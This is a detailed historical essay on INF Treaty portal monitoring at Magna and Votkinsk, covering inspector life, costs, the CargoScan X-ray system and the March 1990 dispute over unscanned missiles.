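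Hercules was a private company whose plant had been designated by two governments. It now had to run the factory behind a new fence, and its staff had to learn to work with Soviet officers outside the gate. The company and the agency trained all employees and senior managers on the treaty and on security precautions. Congress, senior officials and the press followed the preparations closely. A week before the inspectors arrived, Lajoie visited Utah and praised the company's cooperation after what he called a difficult start. He also promised that escorts would make sure the Soviets did what they had to, "but no more". One point in the GAO review was that, in later treaties, contractors should have a chance to react to proposals that affect their property.

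About 400 to 500 vehicles a week entered and left the fenced area. The Soviet inspectors observed every vehicle that left, at the portal or at the two exits, and made random patrols along the fence. Samarin told a reporter that his people worked 24-hour shifts at three-day intervals.

The American side declared larger loads and sent them along the portal road, where Soviet inspectors used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to check whether the cargo exceeded the size of a Pershing II first stage, 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter. If it did, they could inspect it. The cargo was often a live rocket motor, which they examined in anti-static suits. In December 1989 the Memorandum of Agreement cut the length threshold to 3.25 metres, which brought more loads under inspection. Harahan does not say why the two sides changed it. Perhaps a Pershing motor could have left the plant without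 some of its attached parts, making it shorter than its declared length, but that is a guess.

The Soviet post needed much less hardware than the American one. In late July 1988 a Soviet cargo plane brought a building in four prefabricated modules and two small booths for the side exits, which American officials examined at the airport. The modules went onto concrete foundations in early October, and by mid-month the inspectors were watching the portal from inside the building. Traffic lights, gate switches and television cameras followed during the year. The Soviet Union had the same right as the United States to use an imaging system, but chose not to.

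The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) attributed this choice to apparent confidence in visual inspection and a wish to save money. An explanation at least as good is that a Pershing II stage had no canister around it, so the inspectors at Magna could measure it with a tape and a rod.

### Each post as an argument at the other

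Because the two sides had nearly the same rights, each government judged its own inspectors' treatment by how the other side's inspectors were living. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Utah. Englund and Connell alternated between Votkinsk and Washington every three to four weeks, and whichever of them was in Washington often flew to Magna to hear first-hand about the Soviet inspections and the escorts. He could then answer complaints about Magna when he returned to Votkinsk.

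Lajoie had a similar advantage in Washington, since his agency both sent inspectors and escorted Soviet ones. He said he liked "having both sides of the coin" because reciprocity mattered so much in this treaty. Soviet questions from Magna went to his headquarters, which worked out the answers with other departments. Harahan names two principles that kept emerging from these exchanges: following the treaty and treating the two groups of inspectors alike.

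The two agencies agreed that the host would build permanent housing for the inspectors within the first year and that the inspecting side would pay for it. At Magna the Americans offered two sites, and the Soviets picked five acres in West Jordan, a small town about eight miles from the plant. The US government proposed a $1.6 million apartment complex for 30 people, with a clubhouse, a swimming pool, a spa, a jogging path and a tennis court, and the Soviets accepted. Work began in October 1988, and the Americans briefed the Soviet team chief on progress each week. The Soviet inspectors moved in on 18 April 1989, about two weeks after the Americans moved into their quarters at Votkinsk, according to the Federation of American Scientists text of Harahan's history. The shared deadline would explain some of this close timing, but each side also knew that a delay at one site would be raised at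 the other.

Officers at the plants settled small matters themselves. At Magna the two team chiefs met every week, and the American commander, Lieutenant Commander James Szatkowski, went over the plans for foundations, sewage and electrical power with the Soviet chief. Questions the officers could not settle went to their governments and then to the Special Verification Commission in Geneva, which began meeting in June 1988 and spent much of its first 18 months on the two portals.

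The outcome was the Memorandum of Agreement of December 1989. Much of it concerned matters that had come up in the day-to-day running of the posts, such as the number of exits, radios for inspectors on perimeter patrol to call their office, procedures for rotating staff, and inspectors' visits to their own embassy. The two governments needed this second document after more than a year of practice, which suggests that the treaty text had settled little about how the posts would run.

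Reciprocity worked well for issues that arose at both plants, such as housing. It helped much less with CargoScan, because the Soviets had no imaging system at Magna to compare it with or use in bargaining.

### Living under escort

The two sides' inspectors had equal rights, but their daily lives differed. The Soviet inspectors lived in an ordinary American town and received more invitations than they could accept. Service clubs, community groups and businesses asked them to speak, and the Soviet team chief decided which invitations to take. They also went to sports events, always with American escorts, who drove them. They were not allowed to visit private homes.

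The Americans lived in a compound next to the plant, in a closed city where they were the only foreigners. Before he left, Porter said he assumed the Soviets would observe every movement. The fullest first-hand account is a November 1992 letter by Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in February 1991, describing the routine. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces it in Harahan's history. The permanent compound had been open for almost two years when she arrived, so conditions in 1988 were, if anything, harder.

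Sanders and 29 others lived on about two and a half acres. Inspectors had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave, and the Soviets, later the Russians, refused about as often as they agreed. Outside, inspectors always had an escort and had to keep to the place or activity they had named. Every inspector, whatever their profession, also took 12-hour watches several times a week, day or night, in a small metal building full of monitoring equipment. Sanders, who had worked in trauma centres in California, mostly treated sports injuries at Votkinsk.

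Ritter remembers mosquitoes and ticks in summer, mud in spring and autumn, and an endless poker game in an unauthorised recreation room in the basement of one of the housing blocks. He also read the local Communist Party newspaper, which under Gorbachev's policy of openness had begun to print real investigations of life in the city.

The Soviet defence ministry had hurriedly recruited young women with language degrees as interpreters, and the American inspectors were mostly men. At least half a dozen marriages followed, according to The Moscow Times, and some people joked that INF stood for "International Nuptial Foundation". Security officers on either side might have been less amused, because governments fear long personal contact when they admit foreigners to a weapons plant. But neither post had a reported spy scandal by the end of 1989, and the major dispute in 1990 was over the CargoScan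 machine.

### What it cost

The best estimates of American spending come from the US Congressional Budget Office and are in 1990 dollars.

| | Magna (hosting) | Votkinsk (inspecting) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the post | $105–110 million | $45–50 million |
| Running it, per year | $20–30 million | $10–20 million |

Hosting 30 Soviet inspectors at Magna cost the United States more than keeping 30 Americans in the Urals. The Congressional Budget Office reports that the government spent roughly $100 million improving communications security around Magna, so that the Soviets could not pick up information unrelated to the treaty. That would account for nearly all the cost of setting up the Magna post. The fence and escorts were minor expenses, and the apartments with the swimming pool cost $1.6 million, which the Soviet side was to pay.

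Running costs were higher for the host for a similar reason. Escorts had to go with the inspectors whenever they left their quarters, interpreters had to be available at all hours, and security staff guarded against attacks on the inspectors and spying by them. Lajoie said he had about as many Americans at Magna as there were Soviets.

Staff made up a smaller share of the cost at Votkinsk than one might expect. The Congressional Budget Office's general rates for inspectors were $500 a day for a contractor and $250 for a member of the military, including benefits and expenses. At those rates, 23 contractors and seven officers would cost just under $5 million a year. Most of the rest presumably went on flights, supplies, spare parts and support staff outside the Soviet Union. The office counted about 15 crew changes a year at each site.

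Trembley's figures, which come from the inspection agency, are of similar size. He puts the cost of the Votkinsk monitoring system at $12.4 million, excluding research and testing, and the cost of installing, running and supplying the site from June 1988 to July 1989 at more than $10 million. He warned that the true total was higher because the Soviet Union had not yet billed the United States for site preparation and transport.

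None of these numbers is precise. The GAO found the treaty's costs hard to identify because agencies did not always record them separately and left the salaries of full-time military staff out of their accounts. The Congressional Budget Office tried to get around this by estimating what a private firm would charge for the same work. Even so, the two portals were clearly the largest part of the treaty's yearly cost to the United States, at $30–50 million of a total of $35–75 million. The short-notice inspections of bases cost $12 million at most.

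The Soviet Union's spending is much harder to estimate. Its inspectors used a tape, a rod, some cameras and four prefabricated modules, and many of them flew on Aeroflot instead of military aircraft. But at Votkinsk the Soviet Union also had to build a foreign compound, provide escorts and interpreters around the clock, and protect the secrets of an active missile plant from people who lived 50 yards from its main exit.

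## 1987 to January 1990: what CargoScan measured and why it was late

The American inspectors at Votkinsk needed CargoScan, an X-ray machine big enough for a railcar, to distinguish an SS-25 from an SS-20 without opening the canister. The US government had planned on it from the beginning, but the X-ray source was not installed until January 1990, a year and a half after the first team arrived.

### A railcar on a cable

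The inspectors attached the railcar to a cable, which pulled it slowly between a fixed X-ray source and an array of detectors. The beam was a thin vertical fan, so it crossed only a narrow slice of the car at a time. As the car moved, a computer assembled the slices into a picture, much as a photocopier scans a page.

According to the Memorandum of Agreement, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, Bechtel National supplied the system, American Science and Engineering made the imaging equipment, and Varian Associates made the X-ray source, a linear accelerator called the Linatron 3000. A linear accelerator produces X-rays by speeding up electrons and firing them into a metal target.

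These X-rays had to pass through the wall of the car, the canister and a motor full of solid propellant. A hospital X-ray machine produces photons of around 0.1 million electronvolts (MeV), while the Linatron produced photons of up to 9 MeV. In the spectrum the two governments agreed on, about 60% of the photons were below 0.9 MeV and fewer than 4% were above 4 MeV, but the higher-energy photons were the most likely to reach the detectors.

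At 50 pulses a second, the rate for the Soviet Union's 50-hertz electricity, the cable pulled the car at 15 centimetres a second. The car moved three millimetres between pulses, and the machine used three pulses for each pixel of the image. (That makes nine millimetres per pixel, but the Memorandum gives the nominal resolution as 7.2. The two figures agree only if the car ran at the slowest speed the rules allowed, 20% below normal.)

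The Protocol allowed only "non-damaging" imaging, and the missile was full of live fuel. The Memorandum limits the strength of the source, its distance from the car and the width of the beam. A rough calculation from those limits gives a dose of about a tenth of a rad at any point on the side of the car in one pass, less than a patient usually receives from a hospital CT scan.

### Why one length was enough

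The image had to show the length of the second stage, which was 3.07 metres on the SS-25 and 2.87 metres on the SS-20. The difference covered more than 20 pixels, so an inspector could easily see it.

Measurement error narrows the margin. For missiles and stages covered by the treaty, the two governments had agreed to accept measurements within 3% of the declared figure. With the same tolerance, an SS-25 stage could have measured as little as 2.98 metres and an SS-20 stage as much as 2.96, a difference of two or three pixels. CargoScan had to be more accurate than that, and at 7.2 millimetres per pixel it could be, as long as the ends of the stage were sharp. The Memorandum therefore required that the ends not fall at the extreme edges of the image, where the quality might be poor.

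Measuring this one length could reveal both ways of cheating that worried the Americans. The second stage would have measured 20 centimetres short if the SS-25 canister had held either a complete SS-20 or a hybrid with a third stage on top of two SS-20 stages.

For short inspections at declared bases, the Memorandum provides for detectors that measure neutrons from the front of a canister, because the SS-20's three warheads should give a different pattern from the SS-25's one. But missiles left Votkinsk before receiving their warheads (Lifflander 2015, The Moscow Times), so a neutron detector at the gate would have had nothing to measure. Inspectors there had to look at the missile's structure instead, most of which the Soviet Union wanted to keep secret.

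### What the image left out

Slides from Sandia National Laboratories on its arms control work include two competing requirements for monitoring equipment. The equipment must distinguish permitted weapons from forbidden ones, and it must protect sensitive information unrelated to the treaty. An X-ray of the whole missile would have shown whether it was permitted, but would also have revealed sensitive information.

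The negotiators responded by limiting the image to a small part of the missile. It could cover the cylindrical part of the second stage, plus 25 centimetres beyond one end and seven beyond the other. This came to 3.39 metres of a canister about as long as the SS-20's, which was 19 metres. A band extending 69.5 centimetres on either side of the missile's centre line had to stay blank, so the image could show only one strip along the top of the missile and another along the bottom.

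The two strips were enough to measure length and diameter. The curved ends of the motor casing crossed the edges of the blank band at four points, and all four had to appear in the image. The distance between the front pair and the back pair gave the length, and the missile's outer edges in the two strips gave the diameter. The blank band hid the middle of the motor, where an image could have shown how the propellant was shaped around its hollow core. That shape largely determines how a solid motor burns, so it was presumably among the things Soviet engineers most wanted to hide.

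The Soviet side had several ways to enforce these limits during a scan:

- Soviet staff put two markers on the outside of the railcar. The inspectors switched the beam on when the first marker reached it and off when the second did, so the beam was on for only about 23 seconds.
- Soviet staff supplied the figures for setting the height of the detector array, watched the inspectors set it and confirmed the result. They could also put shielding in front of parts of the missile that the beam was not supposed to reach.
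- They attached small radiation detectors to the side of the car, inside and outside the permitted zone. Both sides read these after the scan, which showed where the beam had fallen.
- The inspectors could not switch the machine on, even for a test, without telling the Soviet side first. Soviet staff could measure the strength and timing of the beam with their own instruments.

If an image covered too much, the inspectors had to erase it while Soviet escorts watched, scan the car again and explain the repeat in the monthly report. If the image was within the limits, they stored it permanently at the portal and printed two copies, which an inspector and an escort signed.

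These precautions were necessary because nothing in the machine limited it to missile stages. Volberding, Reiter and Khan (1995), in *Design and implementation of three-month intensive cargo inspection test*, describe a "direct descendant" of the Votkinsk system at the port of Tacoma, Washington, which a research programme used to inspect 2,676 cargoes in three months. The same kind of system could also record a whole missile, so the host had to rely on its markers, shields and detectors, and on knowing what the computer kept.

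The United States wanted the same protection at home. The Soviet side had agreed not to install imaging equipment at Magna for the time being, and in return its inspectors could look at and measure every large rocket stage that left the plant. Either side could end this arrangement. If that happened, the Memorandum required the Soviet side to explain, before using a machine of its own, how the design kept it from imaging excluded parts of a missile, how the system stored and reviewed its data, and how its safety controls worked. The two sides would also have to agree on how to use it.

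### Every canister instead of eight

Until CargoScan worked, the inspectors had only their eight interior viewings a year. The Protocol counts these by calendar year, but the Memorandum defines a calendar year as 12 months from the treaty's entry into force, so the count restarted each 1 June and Harahan's "treaty year" is correct. The plant's output is not public, so the 40 canisters a year in the following example are an assumption.

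Suppose one of the 40 holds a disguised SS-20 and the inspectors choose their eight at random. They have an 8 in 40, or 20%, chance of opening that one. If three of the 40 hold disguised SS-20s, the chance of missing all three is 32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38, or about 50%, so the chance of finding at least one is also about 50%. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of production.

| Canisters leaving in a year | 1 disguised | 3 disguised | 10 disguised |
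|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 81% | over 99% |
| 40 | 20% | 50% | 92% |
| 80 | 10% | 27% | 67% |

On these figures, eight viewings were already a fairly good defence against large-scale smuggling. They would probably have exposed a programme of ten missiles a year within a year or two. The Soviet Union eliminated 654 SS-20s under the treaty, so a handful of hidden ones would have added little to its forces. A government considering cheating also has to weigh what would happen if the other side found even one missile. The State Department could have made a respectable case that the treaty was verifiable without X-rays.

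But the calculation assumes that the plant could not react to the inspectors, when its staff knew how many viewings they had used. If the inspectors chose eight canisters at random, then in 80% of years they would use their last viewing before the year's final canister came out. The plant could then ship a disguised missile without risk. To prevent this, the inspectors would have had to save at least one viewing until the end of May, leaving fewer for the rest of the year.

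The viewings also had a more basic gap. The third stage hid the second, so a hybrid could have passed all eight viewings until the two sides agreed on an instrument to measure the second stage. Two years after the treaty was signed, the Memorandum still left a blank for that instrument, with a promise to agree on one.

CargoScan would close both gaps, because the inspectors could scan every declared missile and measure its second stage. In the example, the chance of finding a single disguised missile would rise from 20% to nearly 100%, and the plant would gain nothing by waiting.

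The chance would still fall short of 100% because machines break down. If the inspectors could not repair CargoScan within four hours, the railcar could leave without a scan. However, if the Soviets had caused the fault, or if it was due to events outside anyone's control, the car had to stay until the machine worked. This rule seems well designed, since the Americans had an incentive to keep their equipment running and the Soviets had nothing to gain by damaging it. The inspectors could also use one of their eight viewings on a car that left without a scan. The rule did not cover disputes over whether the inspectors could start using a working machine.

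### From Albuquerque to Votkinsk

When the treaty gave each side the right to use imaging equipment, the United States did not yet have a finished machine. According to Harahan's history on the Federation of American Scientists site, the American portal equipment was still in research, development and acquisition when the On-Site Inspection Agency started work in January 1988.

Sandia, which had built the demonstration portal in Albuquerque, was also involved in the X-ray system. In a letter that opens the laboratory's *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989), Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, described the Albuquerque site, the Technical On-site Inspection Facility, as the national test bed for portal technology and the prototype for the Votkinsk portal. Volberding and his co-authors report that the contractor ASEC, which supported the US Air Force at Sandia, helped develop and test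 the X-ray system. The full-scale model that Soviet officials saw in Albuquerque in April 1988 therefore showed equipment that the Americans were still developing.

The rules for using the equipment were also unfinished. American and Soviet experts had worked out some inspection procedures that spring in Moscow, Washington and Vienna. At its first session, in June and July 1988, the Special Verification Commission agreed to apply them "provisionally" until it could write permanent ones, according to the Federation of American Scientists text of Harahan's history. The commission did not settle the rules for its own meetings until 20 December 1988, and it took another year to finish the Memorandum of Agreement.

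In the meantime, Soviet engineers at Votkinsk laid the foundation for the CargoScan building, built a rail spur to it and put up a shielding wall. A good deal was still missing in June 1989, when the Americans were celebrating their new compound. The Federation of American Scientists text lists the remaining steps:

1. Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents.
2. Soviet engineers had to finish the buildings.
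3. The United States had to ship the equipment and test its operation and safety.
4. Soviet officials had to approve the equipment and the operating procedures.

The two governments were both responsible for the delay. The Americans chose a complicated machine that was still in development, and then needed Soviet approvals and construction before they could install it. Harahan describes no deliberate obstruction in this period. Some Soviet officials may still have been in no hurry, since the machine would show the inside of one of their newest missiles. But the development work, approvals and construction are enough to explain a long wait, and the work went faster in the summer and autumn of 1989. All the modules were in place by mid-November, according to the Federation of American Scientists text, and Soviet officials then said the final installation could go ahead.

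By then almost a year had passed since 1 December 1988, the treaty's deadline for making a permanent monitoring system possible. In the Memorandum, the two governments agreed that either side could still install agreed equipment after the deadline. This protected the American right to install CargoScan, which had not been ready in time.

### What the Memorandum of Agreement settled

Ambassadors Steven Steiner and Mikhail Strel'tsov signed the Memorandum in Geneva on 21 December 1989. Its annex on portal equipment is detailed enough to list the model numbers of the cameras, printers and floppy disk drives, and to include the sauna among the buildings that the American telephone system would connect.

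The Memorandum also closed a gap in the inspection rules for railcars that could hold a bare SS-20 but were too short for one in its canister. The Soviet side had addressed this gap in May 1988 with an assurance. At Votkinsk, every railcar at least 14 metres long now had to be open to inspection, whatever it carried. In exchange, the two sides agreed not to weigh vehicles, though either could return to the weight rules with six months' notice. They postponed data authentication, which either side could add once both had agreed on the devices and how to use them.

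At least ten days before delivering new equipment, the inspecting Party had to send a list of it, with the weight and size of each load and the place at the portal where each major item would go. The host examined the cargo, and the two sides drew up a joint inventory. Once both had signed it, the inspecting Party could "begin installing and using" the equipment, while the host could watch the installation, testing and operation. Read alone, these rules suggest that the inspectors needed no further permission after the inventory was signed.

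The inspectors also had to give the host the installation drawings and manuals, and discuss them, before starting the work they described. They had to do the same with the operating, maintenance and repair manuals before using them at the site. This gave the host time to study a machine before anyone switched it on. But the rule did not mention Soviet approval or limit how long a discussion could last. A host that was unhappy with a manual could say that the discussion was still going on, and the inspecting Party could reply that it had already provided and discussed the manual, as the rule required.

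If equipment turned out to be capable of doing something unconnected with the treaty, the inspecting Party had to stop using it and remove it from the country, even if it was already in operation. Applied strictly, this rule could have disqualified CargoScan, because any machine that can X-ray two strips of a missile can also X-ray the rest. The better reading is that the negotiators had approved CargoScan by name and had dealt with the risk through the shields, markers and scanning limits. The Soviet side could still object to a feature that those rules did not cover, such as the way the computer stored its data.

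The Memorandum did not specify who decided whether cargo such as CargoScan had an improper function. Its rule applied when "it is established" that the equipment could do something other than its intended job. For the small items that inspectors carried into the country themselves, the team leader could explain what an item was for, but if the escort remained unconvinced, the item did not go to the site.

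After CargoScan was installed, the two sides' staff at Votkinsk had three months to test the radiation detectors that would show where the beam fell. They also had to agree on "objective criteria" for deciding whether the machine was working properly when an image was too poor to use. The Memorandum does not make clear whether the inspectors could scan missiles before these tasks were finished.

The Linatron was installed in January 1990. American experts tested the system and declared it ready for use. By late February, Soviet officials were objecting to how the Americans planned to operate it, according to the Federation of American Scientists text, and on 1 March they did not agree to have a railcar scanned.

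## March 1990: three missiles leave Votkinsk without a scan

In February 1990 the Americans at Votkinsk declared CargoScan ready and said that every missile leaving the plant now had to go through it. Soviet officials disagreed. Late that month they raised the storage of images on magnetic tape, the joint procedures for operating the machine, and X-ray safety with the American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson. According to Harahan, Peterson answered them point by point, citing the INF Treaty and the two-month-old Memorandum of Agreement as his authority for using CargoScan and for how he planned to use it. The Soviet officials did not accept this, and the next missile was almost ready to leave.

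### 1 March: a railcar with nowhere to go

On Thursday 1 March the Soviet side declared that a railcar held a missile. American inspectors climbed in and measured the canister by hand, as their teams had done since 1988. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, described the episode 25 years later in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, published in The Moscow Times. He remembers the lights failing briefly while the team measured, and the smell of fresh green paint. Peterson then asked for a scan.

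To scan a railcar, the Americans needed Soviet staff to move it into position and fit the markers and radiation detectors. On 1 March the Soviets would not move the car to CargoScan.

They did agree to move it into the heated building in the American compound where inspectors looked inside canisters. Lifflander says the White House had asked the Kremlin for a time-out. The car stayed there for eight days while senior officials in both capitals discussed what to do.

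Harahan writes that the Americans kept the car under constant observation. Lifflander says the watch was joint, because two Soviet soldiers with Kalashnikovs accompanied every missile and stayed with this one. He says the guards laid their weapons on the floor while the group threw a foam football around.

### 9 March: the canister opens and the cars leave

On the evening of Friday 9 March, plant officials said the car would leave the building and the American area immediately. They also said more missiles would follow without a scan.

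Peterson declared that the Soviet side had denied the United States its treaty right to image the missile. He called for photographs, which under the Memorandum the host took with an instant camera on a tripod and a measuring rod in the frame. Each side kept a copy. He also asked the Soviets to open the canister as one of the year's eight interior viewings.

The Soviets agreed to the viewing and took off the end of the canister. The inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages. A Soviet crew then moved the car out of the building, the Soviets again demanded that the Americans let it go unscanned, and it left in the dark. Two more railcars with missiles left later that day. The inspectors measured both by hand and objected, but neither car went through CargoScan.

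The inspectors could protest but could not stop a Soviet locomotive. According to Lifflander, Washington had formally given the team at Votkinsk full authority to make decisions because the previous two years had gone smoothly. That authority covered what the Americans requested and put on record, and Peterson used most of it that evening.

### Where the accounts differ

*U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets*, published in the Los Angeles Times on 15 March, gives a different chronology, citing unnamed American officials. A US government report of March 1993, which the physicist David Hafemeister excerpts in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, gives another figure for how long the refusal lasted.

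| | Harahan | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Signing of the Memorandum | December 1989 | More than a year before March 1990 (Los Angeles Times) |
| Installation of the machine | X-ray source in January 1990 | February 1990 (Los Angeles Times) |
| Delay of the first railcar | 1 to 9 March | At least a day (Los Angeles Times) |
| Departure of the three railcars | Friday 9 March | Saturday 10 March (Los Angeles Times) |
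| End of the refusal | Scanning under way by the end of March | After ten days (1993 report, in Hafemeister) |

Harahan is more reliable on nearly all of these points. The Memorandum is dated 21 December 1989, which settles the first row. The newspaper's source may have been thinking of an earlier document. The Federation of American Scientists text of the Memorandum refers to an "Agreed Statement" of 8 December 1988 on inspecting large railcars, and that date would fit "over a year ago", though this is only a guess.

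Lifflander, who was there, also dates the first departure to Friday 9 March. The time difference cannot explain why the newspaper gave Saturday, because Friday evening in Votkinsk was still Friday in Washington. The last car may have left after midnight, and the officials in Washington may have dated the departure by that car. A ten-day refusal counted from 1 March would also end on the 10th. The one-day difference does not affect the dispute.

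### Did the Americans have the right to scan?

The American legal case was strong. The Protocol had given inspectors the right to image declared missiles since 1988, and the Memorandum named CargoScan and its manufacturers. The Memorandum also stated that the Soviet side "shall ensure" that the inspectors received an image of the second stage, and refusing to move the car is hard to reconcile with that obligation.

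The Memorandum's rules for Magna also support the American reading. If the Soviet Union wanted an imaging machine there, the two sides had to agree on how to use it before installation could begin. So the negotiators knew how to make a machine conditional on the host's agreement, but they wrote no such condition for Votkinsk, for which the Memorandum already contained pages of operating procedures.

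The Soviets had a stronger case on whether the machine was ready. The Memorandum allowed three months for testing the radiation detectors, a period that, counted from January, ran into April. Every scan needed these detectors, so if the tests were unfinished on 1 March, nobody could have carried out a scan exactly as agreed. Harahan does not say how far the tests or the talks on criteria for poor images had progressed.

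This argument could only have justified a short delay. The Soviet Union shared the duty to finish the tests on time, and the Memorandum let the two sides use both types of detector if they could not choose between them.

Harahan, the American agency's own historian, also supports the Soviet side in his account of the previous summer. His list of the steps remaining in June 1989, in the Federation of American Scientists text, put Soviet approval "before scanning operations could begin". But that was six months before the Memorandum, and Peterson could reasonably say that the later document had replaced approval with discussion. A Soviet official who had spent 1989 expecting to approve the machine could just as reasonably have felt that the Americans had skipped a step.

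Neither side acted consistently with its own account of the dispute. The Soviets maintained that CargoScan was not in working order, in which case the rule on breakdowns would have let the car leave after four hours, but they let it wait eight days. The Americans maintained that the obstacle was Soviet conduct. In that case, the same rule suggests that the car should have stayed until a scan was possible, although the rule dealt with faults in the machine and no rule covered a refusal.

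### The Soviet objections one by one

The Memorandum left open to argument whether the X-ray images could be stored on magnetic tape. Storage itself was not in dispute, because the Memorandum provided for the inspectors to store images permanently at the portal. But its equipment list puts tape drives in the portal's data centre, and for CargoScan itself it lists only "data processing equipment" and a "data display system".

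This objection had some substance, because the inspectors' duty to erase an image that covered too much of the missile protects much less if a second copy remains on tape. A recording of the detector readings might also contain detail that a paper print does not show, and analysts could re-examine it years later with better software. This looks like the most serious of the objections, but a change in procedure could address it.

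Lifflander says the Soviets were worried about how a powerful X-ray would affect the missile's solid fuel. This worry was probably misplaced, because the dose from one pass was very small and manufacturers routinely X-ray solid rocket motors from much closer to look for cracks.

The danger to people was more real. The Memorandum allowed the source to produce up to 670 rads a minute at one metre, which would quickly harm anyone who strayed into the beam, and Soviet staff had to work around the machine. The United States had insisted on complete descriptions of the interlocks, warning systems and shielding before installation of a Soviet machine could begin at Magna. So Soviet questions about safety procedures at Votkinsk were fair by Washington's own standard.

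**Differences from the agreed description.** The Los Angeles Times reported a Soviet complaint that some technical factors did not conform precisely to the Memorandum, but did not say which ones. The Soviets could legitimately check this under the Memorandum. Inspectors could use new equipment only after both sides signed an inventory, and the two sides were to sign only if the equipment matched its description. Both sides also had to agree before a component could be replaced with a similar one.

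But the pixel size in the description does not agree with the railcar's normal speed, so an engineer told to look for discrepancies would have found one. It is also unclear how the inventory rule applied to CargoScan, since all the modules were in place by mid-November 1989, a month before the Memorandum was signed.

According to the newspaper, the Soviets wanted to ensure that the machine photographed no more of the missile than it needed to establish the dimensions. The Memorandum's scanning limits already dealt with this at length, so the concern alone was a poor reason to refuse. It was a better reason if the detector tests were unfinished and copies could stay on tape, because the Soviets would then have had no sure way to notice an excessive image or get rid of it.

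The Americans seem to have been right that they were entitled to scan, but somewhat hasty about the date. There is little sign that the Soviet Union wanted to hide a banned missile. It opened the canister when Peterson asked, and it accepted scanning within weeks once the procedures had changed. It may well have wanted to use the first missile as leverage to get those changes.

### What the open canister proved

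An SS-20 has two stages and the inspectors saw three, so the first railcar did not hold a complete SS-20. Lifflander says only that the missile "appeared to be" an SS-25.

Opening the canister was a good substitute for CargoScan against the simplest way of cheating. It could not rule out a more elaborate one, a hybrid built on two SS-20 stages, because the two governments still had not agreed on an instrument for measuring the second stage in an open canister. Nobody has suggested that the Soviet Union was attempting to cheat this way.

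Harahan says only that the inspectors manually examined the cars carrying the other two missiles, which could not settle whether they were SS-25s or SS-20s. He does not explain why Peterson opened one canister and left two closed. One possible reason is the annual quota, which ran from 1 June. The inspectors were in its tenth month and perhaps had few viewings left.

Until then, though, most missiles had left Votkinsk without a scan, and two more added very little to the risk the United States had accepted for 20 months. The Soviet Union would also have been foolish to smuggle out an SS-20 on the night when the Americans were watching most closely and could have asked to open either of the remaining cars.

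The greater damage was to the rule, because if the Soviet side could decide when the machine was ready, the Americans would be back to eight viewings a year for as long as the Soviets kept objecting.

### Helms, the columnists and the fines

CargoScan was the only part of the INF Treaty's verification that was behind schedule, according to Lifflander. Senator Jesse Helms, who had opposed the treaty, and others who shared his view were using the delay as evidence that nobody could verify an agreement with the Soviet Union. The Los Angeles Times reported that the administration expected to sign two more treaties that year, one on nuclear arms and one on conventional forces, and that Baker's intervention showed concern that conservative critics would use Votkinsk against those treaties.

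A second dispute began while the first railcar was still in the inspection building, or within a day of its leaving. News came out that East Germany had been secretly holding 24 Soviet-made SS-23s, a type the INF Treaty banned. Moscow replied that it had transferred the missiles before the treaty took effect, so they belonged to East Germany, which was not a party, and the Soviet Union had no duty to destroy them. A State Department official said the administration was dissatisfied with this explanation.

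These SS-23s were also built at Votkinsk, but if the Soviet account of the dates was right, they left the plant before American inspectors arrived at the gate, so the inspectors could not have caught them. Even so, newspaper readers that week would have learned that the Soviet Union had kept quiet about one set of banned missiles and had then refused to let Americans X-ray three canisters.

The press also exaggerated the scene at the gate. The columnists Evans and Novak wrote in The Washington Post that Soviet guards "drew their pistols against unarmed U.S. technicians". Lifflander calls the claim hysterical. He writes that the guards had no pistols and never pointed their rifles at anyone.

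He was recalling events from 25 years earlier, and he plainly loved the mission, so his word alone might not be enough. But Harahan, who calls the Soviet action "extremely serious", mentions no drawn weapons, and neither does the Los Angeles Times report on Baker's protest about the X-rays. Armed threats against American inspectors would have been a much more serious complaint than an unscanned railcar, and the administration would hardly have left them out of a protest at that level.

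The plant was also under pressure from its customer, the Soviet Defence Ministry, which had made clear that it would fine the plant for late deliveries. The Soviets told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether they would help pay. The sum was tiny compared with the cost of a missile, but almost everyone in Votkinsk depended on the plant for a living, and the managers took it seriously. In the week before the railcar came out, a revered former director of the plant had shot himself. Lifflander attributes this to Parkinson's disease and an inability to adjust to Gorbachev's reforms.

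These pressures help to explain why the wait ended when it did. Two more cars followed the first one out, which suggests that finished missiles were backing up inside the plant. Each further day of talks cost the managers money in fines. The objections behind the delay came partly from people concerned with secrecy, who were not paying those fines.

### Baker's letter and five days in Votkinsk

In the week after the three cars left, Secretary of State James Baker sent a letter of protest to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The Los Angeles Times reported that the letter was believed to be the highest-level complaint about the treaty up to then, and called the disagreement "a narrow technical dispute".

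The two governments agreed to send experts to the plant. George Look, who represented the Secretary of Defense on the Special Verification Commission, led the Americans, and Lev Kokurin, from the defence industry, led the Soviets. They spent five days discussing procedures and technical questions with Peterson, Colonel Connell, who now directed portal monitoring for the On-Site Inspection Agency, and Anatoly Tomilov, who had been dealing with the Americans at Votkinsk since 1988. Lifflander places the visit in the week after the missiles left. If so, the experts began work within days of Baker's letter.

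Under the Memorandum, if the two sides reached preliminary agreement on different procedures that achieved the same results, they could use them on an interim basis until the Special Verification Commission agreed to them. The experts at the meeting could therefore change how CargoScan worked in practice without first taking the changes to Geneva.

Harahan says that the two groups agreed on "technical and operational steps" that met the Soviet concerns and left CargoScan able to do what the Memorandum intended, but he does not name the steps. The 1993 report, in Hafemeister's excerpts, says only that the Soviets had objected to American procedures, which the United States then modified until the Soviets accepted them. Judging only from the complaints, the most likely candidates are the three subjects from late February, especially tape storage, since rules about who holds a tape and when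 to wipe it are easy to revise without changing the machine.

By the end of March the Americans were scanning the missiles that left Votkinsk, after both sides had made concessions. The Soviets accepted that CargoScan was operational, and the Americans changed procedures that Peterson had defended as already authorised.

Other compliance disputes of the period took much longer to resolve. The United States first objected to a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, arguing that its location broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Shevardnadze eventually admitted "a clear violation", according to the New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, which cites the American compliance report of 1990.

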